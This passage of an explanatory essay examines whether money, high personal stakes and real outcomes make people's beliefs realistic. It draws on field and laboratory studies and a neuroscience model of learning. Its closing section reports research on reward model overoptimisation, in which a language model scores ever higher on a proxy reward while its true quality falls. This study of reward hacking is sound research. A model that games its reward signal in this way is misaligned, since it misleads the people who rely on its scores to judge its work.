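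Earlier comparisons were slightly more favorable to the paid methods. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found no difference in average accuracy between the same two methods and a flat fee when they told people the probabilities. The flat fee was the quickest, and the matching method was the hardest to understand. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, asked people in a simple two-player game what they expected to happen. Unpaid answers were as accurate as paid ones, but paid answers better predicted what people then did in the game.

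That last result is the opposite of what Bullock and colleagues found in their 2008 prize draw, where unpaid answers predicted people's votes better than paid ones did. The difference makes sense, because someone playing a game for money needs an accurate view of her opponent, while a voter can choose a candidate without knowing the unemployment rate.

Unpaid answers may still be untrustworthy when people have a reason to slant them. In the 2026 comparison, participants had nothing to gain from misreporting a probability that the experimenters had given them, so there was no cheering or boasting for money to discourage. When a partisan answers questions about her own president, however, payment may discourage cheering and also add errors of its own. Random errors make a real effect of payment harder to detect, while errors that all lean towards the middle may exaggerate it.

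A flat bonus for naming the right answer avoids much of this problem, because people can understand it at once.

### The pleasure of betting on oneself

The matching-probabilities method has a further weakness when the belief is about one's own ability. It pays a person either for her performance or according to a random draw, and many people would rather win through skill than luck. Overstating her chance of success makes it more likely that her prize will depend on her performance.

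Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, measured this preference with 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich. Before a logic quiz, the students stated their chance of scoring in the top half. One group faced the usual method, in which the alternative to betting on the quiz was a random draw. The other group bet on their own performance whatever they reported, because their alternative was a bet on having succeeded in a randomly chosen round of an earlier test of memory for strings of numbers. For each student, the researchers adjusted the probability that success in that round would pay out, so that the overall odds were the same as with the random draw.

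The average stated chance was 64.2% with the usual method and 54.5% with the new one. The true average must be about 50%, since only half of people can be in the top half. The usual method therefore showed 14.2 points of overconfidence, and 9.7 of those points, or 68%, disappeared when both bets depended on skill. Benoît and colleagues conclude that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence was deliberate exaggeration rather than mistaken belief.

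The estimate depends on students understanding both methods equally well. The new method is arguably more complicated, and if it confused some students into answering closer to 50%, the averages would differ in the same way. Serious confusion is less likely because the students had to answer five questions about the method correctly before continuing.

In Benoît and colleagues' model, people overstate their chances by about 18% of what they believe, so a student who believes she has a 60% chance says 71%. This could make a payment look useless when it had worked. Suppose another student believes she has a 55% chance but boasts of 65% when nobody is paying her. Under the matching method, she stops boasting, but she now wants to bet on herself, so she raises her 55% by 18% and again reports 65%.

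The same preference could make a larger prize look as if it had corrected a belief. The 18% reflects how much people enjoy winning through skill compared with how much they value the €20 prize. If the prize became twice as valuable to them and the enjoyment stayed the same, they would exaggerate by only 9%. The student who believes 60% would then report 65% instead of 71%, although she is exactly as confident as before. (If the enjoyment grows in step with the prize, her report won't change.)

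The binarized scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Under this rule, someone who reports less than a 50% chance of doing well is in effect betting on doing badly. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues found that people dislike such bets, so they have a reason to report a higher chance of success than they believe.

Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiment also used the matching method, and its participants may likewise have enjoyed betting on their own eyesight. But this gave them the same reason to exaggerate their confidence for harmless and threatening patterns, so most of the effect should cancel out when the researchers subtract the results for one from the other. Studies that ask people how good they are, and treat everything above the true average as overconfidence, make no comparison that would remove this effect.

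## Personal stakes outside the experiment

Even a prize worth a month's income is small compared with a diagnosis or a career. Researchers cannot offer stakes like those, so most of the evidence comes from people who already face them. This evidence is harder to interpret than laboratory results, because people with a lot to lose differ from others in many ways, and often nobody knows exactly what they ought to believe. High stakes also do not necessarily reward accuracy, so for each group it matters what they would lose by holding a mistaken belief and whether they can avoid finding out that it is mistaken.

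### A test that few people take

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. It causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems, and leads to death about 20 years after it begins. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to find out for certain from a blood test whether they have the gene.

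In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) analysed ten years of data on 1,001 Americans and Canadians who knew they were at risk of Huntington disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. About every nine months, participants estimated their chance of carrying the gene, from 0 to 100. Clinicians also examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. The researchers could therefore compare each person's belief with the probability implied by their symptoms, after allowing for the many early signs that people miss in themselves.

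People with few signs of the disease put their chance at about 40% on average, when it was really about 50%. As the signs became clearer, the true probability rose towards 100%, but the average belief rose only to just over 50%. Untested participants whose signs made clinicians at least 99% sure of the disease put their own chance at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance.

Their plans matched what they said. People who were sure they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as people who were sure they didn't, and they more often made major changes to their finances. Untested people mostly behaved like those who were sure they were healthy, even when their symptoms implied a risk above 90%, although those at this level of risk showed some sign of retiring earlier. If untested people had known the truth and only told the interviewers otherwise, their plans would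 probably have reflected it.

Only about 7% took the test during the ten years. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the consultations that most centres require might have doubled the bill. When the study's researchers asked people why they hadn't taken it, 60% said an important reason was that they preferred to live with uncertainty, 20% said this of the financial cost, and 8% of the time involved.

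### Why a high stake can keep people from the truth

Someone at risk of Huntington's disease has good reason to want accurate beliefs, since she has to decide when to retire and whether to have children. But she also has an enormous stake in the outcome, which makes hope valuable to her, and she can keep that hope by not taking the genetic test.

Oster and colleagues describe this choice with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. In its simplest form, a woman who hasn't taken the test believes that she is healthy and plans accordingly, unless her risk is very high. Let p be her true risk, Ω what she loses by planning for a healthy life when she is ill, δ the weight she gives to feeling good about the future now, and C the cost of the test. The test is then worth

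p(Ω − δ) − C

If she has the gene, the test prevents the planning mistake, Ω, but takes away the comfort of believing she is healthy, δ. If she doesn't have it, the only effect is that she has paid for the test, because she already believed she was healthy.

Suppose Ω is 0.5, δ is 0.4 and C is 0.06, on a scale where 1 is the value of being healthy and having planned for it. At a 50% risk, the test is worth 0.05, which is less than C, so she doesn't take it. If symptoms raise her risk to 70%, the test is worth 0.07, which is more than C, so she does. Someone who took no comfort from hope would value the same test at 0.25 at a 50% risk. Someone whose δ is larger than her Ω will never take it, however likely she is to be ill.

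The data fit this account fairly well. Participants were most likely to take the test when clinicians had seen the clearest signs, and many did so soon after their symptoms got worse. Older people without symptoms, who were less likely to have the disease, were no more eager to take it. Many people also took the test after they had acknowledged their symptoms (30% in this study and 75% in another). By then they had little hope left to protect, and a positive result could serve as proof in a disability claim. If expense had been the main obstacle, it should have deterred them too.

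But the simple model predicts that people will put their risk at zero until their actual risk is very high, and most named a figure in between. Mayraz's theory, in which people don't weigh comfort against the consequences of error, also fits much of the evidence, though it fits the late tests less well. The Huntington's study is therefore better evidence that people avoid frightening information than that they adjust their beliefs to the consequences of a mistake.

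### Symptoms that patients can't see in themselves

The disease itself can also make people unaware that they have it. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* that the disease disrupts brain areas associated with anosognosia, in which brain damage stops people from recognising their own impairments. They review studies in which patients underestimated their own difficulties but judged other people's accurately. In one study of people who knew they carried the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. They could no longer hope that they had escaped the gene, though they might still have hoped that the illness hadn't begun.

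Klinowski and Paulsen also note that the share of people who claimed to have no risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. In the economic model, that share should never rise with the true risk, because a mistake does more harm as the risk grows. A loss of awareness that worsens with the disease would easily explain this pattern.

This is a serious objection to the most striking figures, such as the 52% average among people who were almost certainly ill. The smaller gap among people with few signs is weak evidence because the risk falls as people grow older without symptoms, so some of those who said 40% may have been about right.

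Impaired awareness can't explain why so many people told the researchers that they preferred uncertainty, or why some of them got tested when their symptoms worsened. Oster and colleagues add that people failed to update their beliefs even when their symptoms were mild. People also avoid tests for diseases that don't affect awareness. In Thornton's study of HIV testing in Malawi, which Oster and colleagues cite, 20% of people did not collect their results even though they would have been paid to. The evidence that people avoid the truth is stronger than the evidence about how optimistic they become.

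### Going back to work during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people faced a danger they could not avoid. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, studied American workers whose employers had set a date for their return to the workplace. In May 2020, they asked workers on furlough or working from home about their risk of infection, then compared those about to return with those due back later. Needham (2022), in *Workers returning to the office soon become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*, reports that more than 3,800 people took part.

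People who were due back at work soon were less worried about catching the virus there than people who were due back later. They also expected a milder illness if they caught it, and they thought staying at home was riskier than the others did. These differences were larger among people aged 60 or over and people with certain medical conditions, who had more to fear from the virus.

This is roughly what the theories of wishful thinking predict when the outcome stake rises. Orhun and colleagues think people change their beliefs to manage anxiety, which grows as the return date approaches. The workers had no choice about returning, so a hopeful belief could not lead them to a bad decision about whether to go back. It might still have made them careless about precautions once they were there.

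Workers with earlier dates may also have known more about their employers' safety measures, or worked in places that could reopen early because they were safer. The researchers considered such differences, but the dates were not randomly assigned. General good news about the virus doesn't easily explain the results, because it should have made people less worried about both home and work, and these workers became less worried about one and more worried about the other.

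The study compares workers with one another, so it doesn't show that the more optimistic ones were wrong. Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors*, found that Americans greatly overestimated the absolute risk of economic activities during the pandemic, although they judged reasonably well whether their own risk was higher or lower than other people's. If these workers also overestimated the risk, the ones about to return may have been closer to the truth, even if for the wrong reasons.

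In Armor and Sackett's experiments, by contrast, people became more realistic when they expected to do a task, but they were about to learn their score. A worker who spent a month in the office without falling ill still wouldn't know whether her risk had been 1% or 10%, so she could be hopeful without much fear of being proved wrong, even as the danger got closer.

### A reason to think that cafés are safe

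Islam (2021), in *Motivated Risk Assessments*, randomly varied the temptation to take a risk. In March and April 2021, 434 students at Lund University in Sweden received a voucher for a local café, valid for 14 days. Half got a voucher worth 15 kronor (about $2) and half got one worth 100 kronor ($12). None of the students had been vaccinated, and infections in the region were rising.

The students rated the danger of visiting a café twice, before they knew about the voucher and after it had expired. Those who used the voucher also rated the danger when they activated it, just before they went in. The larger voucher was used by 107 students and the smaller one by 19.

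Over the two weeks, students with the small voucher became slightly more worried as infections rose, while those with the large one became less worried. The two changes differed by 0.24 standard deviations. The larger voucher mainly reduced worry about infecting others. Its estimated effect on students' fear for themselves was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. Islam suggests that the danger to others is harder to judge and so easier to play down, which fits the finding that wishful thinking grows with ambiguity.

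The students also estimated what share of new infections came from visits to cafés and restaurants, with a reward for accuracy. The estimate fell by 3.3 percentage points more among students with the large voucher. The reward makes this a useful check on whether students might have answered to please the researcher, but it went to only one student per survey and was worth at most 500 kronor, or about 15 cents per participant. The two groups' final estimates alone did not differ significantly.

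Students who used their voucher might have become less worried because they saw that the café was quiet. Their answers on the way in are evidence against this. Their worry had already fallen by 0.33 standard deviations since the first survey, before they could see how busy the upstairs tables were, and it did not fall further after the visit. However, only students who had decided to go answered the questions on the way in. Someone whose worry fell for an unrelated reason was more likely to go, so one would expect some drop in this group even without wishful thinking.

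Some students had read about the long-term effects of COVID-19 and the danger to older people before the first survey. They considered cafés riskier than the others did, but Islam found no evidence that the information reduced the voucher's effect on them. Students with the large voucher also remembered their original risk ratings as lower, relative to their actual answers, than students with the small voucher did. This would have made it easier for them to feel that they had never changed their minds.

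These students had less to fear than the older workers in the American study, and they could have stayed away. A few dollars seems to have changed their beliefs about a danger by giving them a reason to want it to be small. Employers or governments that pay people to take risks may have the same effect.

### Managers who forget their bad quarters

Unlike a voucher, a career gives people repeated feedback over months or years. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers at a chain of food and drink shops. The chain ranks its managers against each other every quarter and pays a bonus based on the ranking. The median bonus is about 22% of base salary, ranging from about 13% in the bottom fifth to 36% in the top fifth. Every manager receives a table with the complete ranking and discusses it with a superior.

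In late 2015, Huffman and colleagues asked 239 managers which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. A manager who misses her forecast may have been unlucky, so they also compared each forecast with what the manager's own record suggested. The table shows the results.

| Compared with | Manager's forecast was too high | Manager's forecast was too low |
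|---|---|---|
| The actual result | 47% | 17% |
| A statistical forecast from the past eight quarters | 48% | 21% |
| The manager's most common past result | 43% | 25% |

The statistical forecast covers only the 77 managers with a long enough record. The other comparisons include more people and give a similar picture.

More experienced managers didn't make more accurate predictions. They predicted the right fifth 35.2% of the time, compared with 35.7% for managers with less than two years in the job. This compares different people at one moment, so it could miss some learning if the managers who learned the most had left. But Huffman and colleagues found that overconfident managers were about as likely to stay as the others.

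The researchers also offered managers $1.50 for recalling their rank from two quarters earlier to within ten places. The managers had seen the result about two months before and could not use their phones to look it up. About 56% remembered a rank more than ten places too good, and 24% remembered one more than ten places too bad. On average, the remembered rank was more than 30 places too good. Managers at the very top remembered their results accurately, which suggests that ordinary ranks were less pleasant to remember rather than especially hard to learn.

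Managers with flattering memories were also more likely to make overconfident forecasts. This matches Zimmermann's finding that the effect of bad news about an intelligence test fades within a month, but here the news was about people's actual work. The memories may not have caused the forecasts. A manager who has forgotten her rank might guess it from her good opinion of herself, in which case the confidence came first.

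The large bonuses don't make this a strong test of accuracy incentives, because the firm rewards managers for performing well, not for predicting their performance accurately. Overconfident managers hired fewer assistants and gave their employees less discretion in an experiment on delegation, but they performed no worse than the others. Confidence might even have helped if it made them work harder. The researchers' $22 may have been the only direct reward most of them had for a realistic forecast.

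The feedback was also easy to explain away. Of managers who finished in the middle fifth, only 27% finished there again the next quarter, while 17% dropped to the bottom fifth and 13% rose to the top fifth. A manager with one bad result could reasonably blame bad luck. She would have to remember several bad results to see that she was wrong about herself.

### Truck drivers who expect a better week

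Truck drivers receive feedback far more often. *Worker overconfidence* (Hoffman and Burks, 2020) followed 895 newly trained long-distance drivers at a large American firm for up to two years. Each week, the researchers messaged drivers on their trucks' computers to ask how many paid miles they expected to cover in the next pay week. Long-distance drivers usually earn a fixed amount per mile, so those who cover fewer miles than they expected will notice it in their pay.

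The drivers forecast more miles than they drove, and their average error shrank very slowly. Hoffman and Burks estimate from these forecasts that drivers overrated their underlying productivity by about a third on average and learned much more slowly than Bayesian learners would.

To see how slow this is, suppose a driver averages 1,800 miles a week but believes he averages 2,400, and his weekly total typically varies by 600 miles either way. He can learn little from one bad week. After nine weeks, though, his average so far should be within about 200 miles of his true average, which is 600 miles below what he believes. An unbiased learner who didn't start with a strong opinion would have changed his mind within a couple of months.

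These drivers had a reason to be accurate, because they had to decide whether to stay in the job. Those who expected more miles were less likely to quit. Hoffman and Burks calculate that without overconfidence, drivers would have been moderately better off because they would have made better decisions about leaving, and the firm would have earned much less from training them. A driver who quit in the first year owed the firm $3,500 to $4,000 for training, although the firm collected only about 30% of what it was owed.

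At a second firm, the researchers paid randomly chosen drivers for accurate forecasts. These drivers still predicted too many miles, and the researchers found no evidence that payment changed their forecasts. This suggests that most drivers believed their forecasts. Drivers also knew that the firm would never see their answers, so they had no reason to impress a manager.

On average, drivers answered only 28% of the weekly messages. If optimistic drivers or drivers in an optimistic mood answered more often, the forecasts would overstate the average error, but correcting for this made little difference to the estimates. More importantly, the error may not have been wishful. Traffic, bad weather and slow unloading all reduce a driver's miles, and he may plan for an ordinary week without allowing for them. An experimenter could test this by giving some drivers a reason to hope for a low figure,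 as Mayraz did with his farmers and bakers, but nobody varied what these drivers hoped for.

### Investors, shoppers and fans

Investors can check their actual returns at any time. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, researchers asked investors to recall the returns on their most important recent trades and then look up the real figures. The investors remembered higher returns than they had earned. Those with more flattering memories were more overconfident and traded more often. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky* reports that the research included about 900 investors in total, mostly men.

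In the second study, investors remembered returns as better than they were and also forgot some bad trades altogether. Each bias was associated with overconfidence. The investors reported the real returns themselves, so some may have overstated those too, but this would have made their memories look more accurate than they were. Conlon, an economist who studies memory and beliefs, notes that researchers have also found biased memories alongside biased expectations in people's views of their own self-control.

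Having the correct figure available isn't enough, as with the students in Baoding who could have looked up their mock exam scores. The investors looked up the figure only after the researchers asked them to.

Household spending can be used to check whether people act on the economic forecasts they give in surveys. A Republican who really expects a boom because his party has won the White House might buy a new car. Gerber and Huber (2009), in *Partisanship and Economic Behavior*, found that spending after presidential elections rose more in American counties that favoured the winner's party. But McGrath (2017), in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, showed that this result depended on data from Texas in 1996 and did not recur in the next two elections. Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found that partisan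 differences in economic expectations had grown considerably without any visible effect on household spending.

The simplest explanation is that many of these forecasts are insincere, as in the experiments on inflation where payment moderated people's answers. But a sincere forecast might not affect spending much either. Someone who expects strong national growth may still have the same salary and mortgage, so he has no particular reason to buy a car. Caplan's theory also predicts little effect, because people should be more careful with their own money. County-level spending data can't separate these explanations.

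Fans who won't bet against their team are another case in which actions are a poor guide to beliefs. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick offered college sports fans a free bet that would pay $5 if their own team lost, and more than 45% turned it down. A fan who thinks his team has a 40% chance of losing gives up $2 on average by refusing. The researchers found that optimism didn't explain the refusals, which fits their idea that fans refuse out of loyalty.

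### When feedback makes people realistic

People might become realistic when feedback is prompt, repeated, clear and impossible to avoid, though the field evidence supports some of these conditions better than others.

Repeated feedback alone does little to correct overly positive beliefs. The drivers learned their mileage every week and the managers learned their rank every quarter, but both groups stayed overconfident. The football fans also stayed optimistic, despite seeing a result every week of a season. Each result was clear but was only weak evidence about whether the belief was accurate, because a team with a 70% chance of winning will often lose and a good driver will have bad weeks. To correct the belief, a person has to combine many results, and a selective memory makes that difficult.

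A single Huntington's test settles whether someone carries the gene, so nobody can blame the result on bad luck. After taking the test, many people put their chance of carrying the gene at either 0% or 100%. People who choose to take a test are presumably readier than others to accept its result, so this doesn't show how people would react if they learned their result against their will.

Prompt feedback has the best experimental support, from Drobner's comparison of people who did and didn't expect to learn their true rank. The Baoding students, who were realistic a week before their results, also had to choose a school. The drivers got their results just as quickly, but they had no week-to-week use for their forecasts and only occasionally faced the question of quitting. None of the field studies randomly varied the timing or clarity of feedback, so they can't show how much each difference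 mattered.

An employer could cheaply test the role of memory by showing some managers their last eight rankings just before they make a forecast. If those managers became realistic, their overconfidence would have come from not having the evidence in mind when they forecast. If they stayed overconfident, they would have to be explaining the evidence away.

People may avoid a medical test because a clear result would leave them little room for hope. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test might attract more people, because those who received bad news could still hope it was wrong. The additional people tested would have weaker evidence than the existing test provides, but more than they have now.

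## Real outcomes as a correction to the brain's estimates

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes (2023), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, observes that people don't keep checking an empty wallet in the hope that it has filled up with cash. He takes this as a sign that the brain has effective ways of limiting wishful thinking, though they don't eliminate it. He thinks the brain learns to predict how good a thought or plan will turn out to be, favours the ones it rates highly, and corrects its predictions when real outcomes arrive. If he is right, everyday life should keep people realistic without payment for accuracy, but only about things whose outcomes they experience.

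### Two kinds of learning

In Byrnes's model, one part of the brain builds a picture of the world by predicting what the person will see, hear and feel next. It adjusts the picture when a prediction is wrong, whether or not the news is welcome. For example, a woman who looks into her wallet and sees no money believes it is empty, however much she hoped otherwise.

Another part, the value predictor, estimates how good the current thought is. The brain combines this estimate with signals from innate circuits, such as those for pain, to produce what Byrnes calls valence. As he explains in the introduction to the *Valence* series, a thought with positive valence stays in mind and may lead to action. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and tries another, chosen partly at random.

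Suppose a man is cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. The half-minute climb isn't pleasant, but he keeps going because the predictor assigns a high value to the whole idea. When he puts the sweater on, the warmth activates innate circuits, and this is the ground-truth signal. If the sweater is thin and scratchy, the idea will seem less attractive next time.

It makes sense for the brain not to let reward shape its picture of the world. In Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an animal whose vision is trained by reward. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so the animal would learn not to see lions, and a lion would eat it. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* suggests instead that the brain learns a map of value, which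 the animal uses to move towards better places. An animal with such a map has to recognise lions in order to avoid them.

But people choose what to look at, and Byrnes thinks this is how desires influence beliefs. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't just decide to, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the first fifty. Their brain learns from those stories in the ordinary way, and they end up with a sincere belief based on a lopsided sample.

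The same thing can happen when a person is only thinking. An engineer looking for flaws in her own design has to keep in mind the unpleasant possibility that the product will fail. That makes the search unattractive, so she tends to stop early. The partisans in Prior and colleagues' study may stop searching their memories early for a similar reason.

Anxiety is an exception. A parent whose child is late home keeps imagining accidents, even though each thought is unpleasant. According to Byrnes, anxiety, like an itch, forces attention onto the problem whether or not it is pleasant to think about. This may stop people from ignoring a danger, but it doesn't guarantee a realistic estimate. In Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment, it was the more anxious group that leaned towards the hopeful answer.

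### Established findings and conjecture

Neuroscientists have good evidence for part of this account. Many neurons that release dopamine fire more than usual when a reward is better than the animal expected, and less when it is worse. A value predictor would need such a signal to learn. Recordings from rats' brains also suggest that at a fork in a maze they imagine one route and then the other, as they would if they were comparing plans one at a time.

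Byrnes goes much further in *Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in 2026. He says that more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the amygdala, learns from scratch during a lifetime. He places the innate circuits that provide ground-truth signals mainly in the hypothalamus and the brainstem. He presents the full model as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, another researcher calls it a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but this praise is not a test of the model.

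The biggest step in this argument is from actions to beliefs. Showing that a rat learns which lever brings food doesn't show that the same mechanism makes a voter keep the thought that her party runs the economy well. A commenter on the blog post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* who has worked in computational neuroscience thinks brain anatomy strongly suggests that the system for choosing actions came to choose thoughts as well. The commenter adds that the brain corrects its value estimates only when real outcomes prove them wrong, which doesn't happen often in complicated matters. This is informed opinion, and none of these posts reports an experiment on motivated belief.

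*Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes a different mechanism, in which people have an old, short-sighted planner and a newer, long-range one, and the old planner looks for thoughts that will persuade the new one. Someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening, for example, decides that half an hour less sleep won't matter. Another commenter objects that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets without getting any obvious short-term benefit, unless the belief itself counts as one. In a reply to the post, Byrnes says his theory needs no second planner, because any system that searches for thoughts that seem good will discover the trick of not thinking about unpleasant possibilities.

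The two accounts lead to different predictions about other mammals. If the long-range planner is found mostly in humans, other mammals should show little motivated reasoning. Byrnes expects it in any mammal that plans. He sees no evidence either way, and asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse was engaging in motivated reasoning.

Wishful thinking about a striped patch is hard to explain on either account, because the patch disappears too quickly for anyone to look for better news. Byrnes also describes a second route, in which people use valence to sort things into categories. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology tends to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. A person might likewise sort an unclear patch as "left" when left is the safe side, but that would stretch an idea about concepts to cover perception.

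### The correction rule

The simplest version of such learning fits on one line:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The rate says how much of that error the learner corrects each time.

Suppose a saleswoman expects 80% of her pitches to succeed, but only 20% do, and her learning rate is 0.1. After one average outcome, her estimate is 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.74, so her error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.54. Each such outcome removes a tenth of the remaining error. After ten, her error is 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21, and she expects 41% of her pitches to succeed. Her error is below 0.05 after 24 outcomes, but stays at 0.6 if there are none.

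Each real pitch either succeeds or fails, so her estimate doesn't fall smoothly. From 0.80, a failure lowers it to 0.72 and a success raises it to 0.82. If many saleswomen started at 0.80, their estimates after ten pitches would average 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A higher learning rate would correct the error faster but would also make her overreact to a lucky week.

The amount at stake doesn't appear in the rule. If every sale were worth ten times as much, her estimate of her income from each pitch would start out ten times further from the truth, and each correction would be ten times larger. She would still need ten pitches to remove two-thirds of the error. Higher stakes speed up learning only if they raise the rate, as they presumably do for a child who touches a hot stove once and never again. Otherwise, how much of the error is removed depends on the number of outcomes,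 and high-stakes decisions such as choosing a career or a treatment tend to be rare.

### A price beforehand, a lesson afterwards

People who say that high stakes make us realistic may mean an incentive known beforehand or an outcome experienced afterwards. An incentive, such as a $50 prize for a correct forecast, can make people search, count or check before they answer. It acts through their expectations, so it can work the first time. An outcome comes too late to change the answer already given, but it can improve the next one if the person connects what happened with what she had believed.

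Byrnes observes that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because if they are wrong they get wet. In politics, being wrong has no direct and immediate effect on the person who is wrong. Caplan draws much the same contrast between private and political life but explains it differently. In his theory of rational irrationality, people are careful when they expect to lose something by being wrong, whereas in Byrnes's account they are careful mostly because they have learned from the results of past errors. The theories make different predictions about people who have a lot to lose and no experience, such as a couple buying their first house. Caplan would expect the couple to be fairly realistic, while Byrnes's account gives less reason to expect that.

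Most of the paid experiments varied the payment for accuracy and gave people little feedback on individual answers, so they are weak evidence about whether people learn from outcomes. Engelmann and colleagues delivered real shocks, and these did not reduce later bias. But the shocks came regardless of what participants answered, so answering hopefully did not lead to more pain than answering realistically.

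The football fans in *Hope Over Experience* were paid for accuracy and saw results every week. At a learning rate of 0.1, a 17-week season should have removed about five-sixths of their error, but they were still too optimistic at the end. Either fans learn much more slowly than that, or a defeat doesn't change their next forecast in the way the correction rule describes. The rule is therefore at best an incomplete account of such beliefs, even when outcomes are frequent and public.

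An experiment could separate the effect of a prize for accuracy from the effect of feedback. Researchers would offer the prize to half of the participants. In both the prize and no-prize groups, a random half would be told after every answer whether it was right. Everyone would then answer new questions with neither a prize nor feedback. If the prize had only made people try harder, the prize group should do no better than the no-prize group on these new questions. Participants who had received feedback should still be more realistic than the others if it had taught them something.

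### When outcomes don't teach

The rule corrects only the estimates that people test. Someone who overrates a restaurant goes there and finds out, but someone who underrates it stays away and never learns better. People should therefore correct their overestimates of a plan sooner than their underestimates. The pattern reverses when the news could be frightening, because hope keeps people from checking, as with those at risk of Huntington's disease who never took the test.

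Outcomes can even train people to avoid information. Alexander gives the example of a man who suspects he is behind on his taxes. Each time he opens his budgeting program, he has a bad evening, so he opens it less often and his finances get worse. Under the rule, his predictor has learned correctly, because opening the program does feel bad. The penalty arrives months later, after he has already learned to keep the program closed.

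A short delay is a fairly small problem. Byrnes thinks the man fetching his sweater keeps the idea of it in mind all the way up the stairs, so his brain can link the warmth directly to the idea. But a smoker who falls ill after thirty years has long forgotten the particular evenings when he thought one more cigarette would do no harm. Each cigarette also gave him some immediate pleasure, which was a real outcome too. Until the outcome that matters arrives, the brain can only correct earlier estimates using later ones, which doesn't help if the later ones are just as wrong.

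People often have to interpret outcomes too. A stubbed toe needs no interpretation, but a supporter of a failed government programme can say the other party sabotaged it, and a manager can blame a bad quarter on luck. If the saleswoman explains away half of every disappointment, she learns from them half as fast. Innate circuits can't settle such questions, because they respond to things like pain and warmth, not to whether a policy worked.

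If failures always count for less than successes, the estimate never becomes accurate. Suppose the saleswoman's learning rate is 0.1 after a success but only 0.05 after a failure. Her estimate then settles at around 0.33 instead of 0.20, and more pitches won't bring it any lower.

Forgetting is a problem for the theory itself. Under the rule, a correction stays in the estimate even if the person forgets the event that caused it. But in Zimmermann's experiment, the effect of bad news faded although participants received no new results. This suggests that people at least partly rebuild such beliefs from memory each time, instead of keeping a running estimate. If so, the effect of one painful lesson may wear off, and real outcomes need to be memorable or on record to keep correcting beliefs.

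Finally, the person who holds the belief may not be the one it harms, as with Caplan's voters. A student who visits a crowded café during a pandemic may infect someone he never hears about, so the harm, however serious, doesn't correct his estimate of the risk.

Where outcomes don't correct people's beliefs, Byrnes recommends making people value checking more. They can make being wrong less unpleasant, for example by not tying their identity to a belief, and they can take pride in looking for flaws in their plans. He thinks such habits develop by themselves in areas where mistakes hurt quickly. But he offers no evidence on whether they carry over to other areas, for example whether a carpenter who always measures twice is also more careful about politics.

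### Reward models in machine learning

Engineers meet a related problem when they train language models on human feedback. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so the engineers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model takes the place of human judgement, much as the brain's value predictor takes the place of outcomes that haven't happened yet.

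Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the training goes on for too long in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true reward as often as they liked. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models. At first the true reward rose along with the smaller model's score. Later the score kept rising while the true reward fell, which researchers call overoptimisation.

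For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the true reward, set to zero at its level before this training. d is how far the language model has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant α reflects how much true reward the training gains as the model moves, and the constant β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that gain at larger distances.

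As an illustration, with α = 1, β = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the true reward is 1.0 at a distance of 1 and peaks at about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. It falls to zero at 7.4 and to −1.5 at 10, so by then the model is worse than before training began.

Gao and colleagues discuss two causes that matter here. The first is that any optimiser that picks the highest-scoring answers will pick some that scored well by luck. If luck varies as much as true quality, about half of the apparent advantage isn't real. A person who compares many plans and chooses the one that looks best should also tend to be disappointed, even if she has no wish to fool herself, so disappointment alone doesn't prove wishful thinking. But this luck only slows the rise in true reward. The researchers attribute the fall to a second cause, answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were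 always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after the answers have become tedious.

The obvious remedy is to collect new judgements on the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the distance d into k stages, with fresh judgements at each, should add βd log k to the true reward. In the example, covering a distance of 10 in four stages would raise the true reward from −1.5 to 5.4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same and that each stage starts where the last one ended.

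Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero at those distances, but the gains had levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

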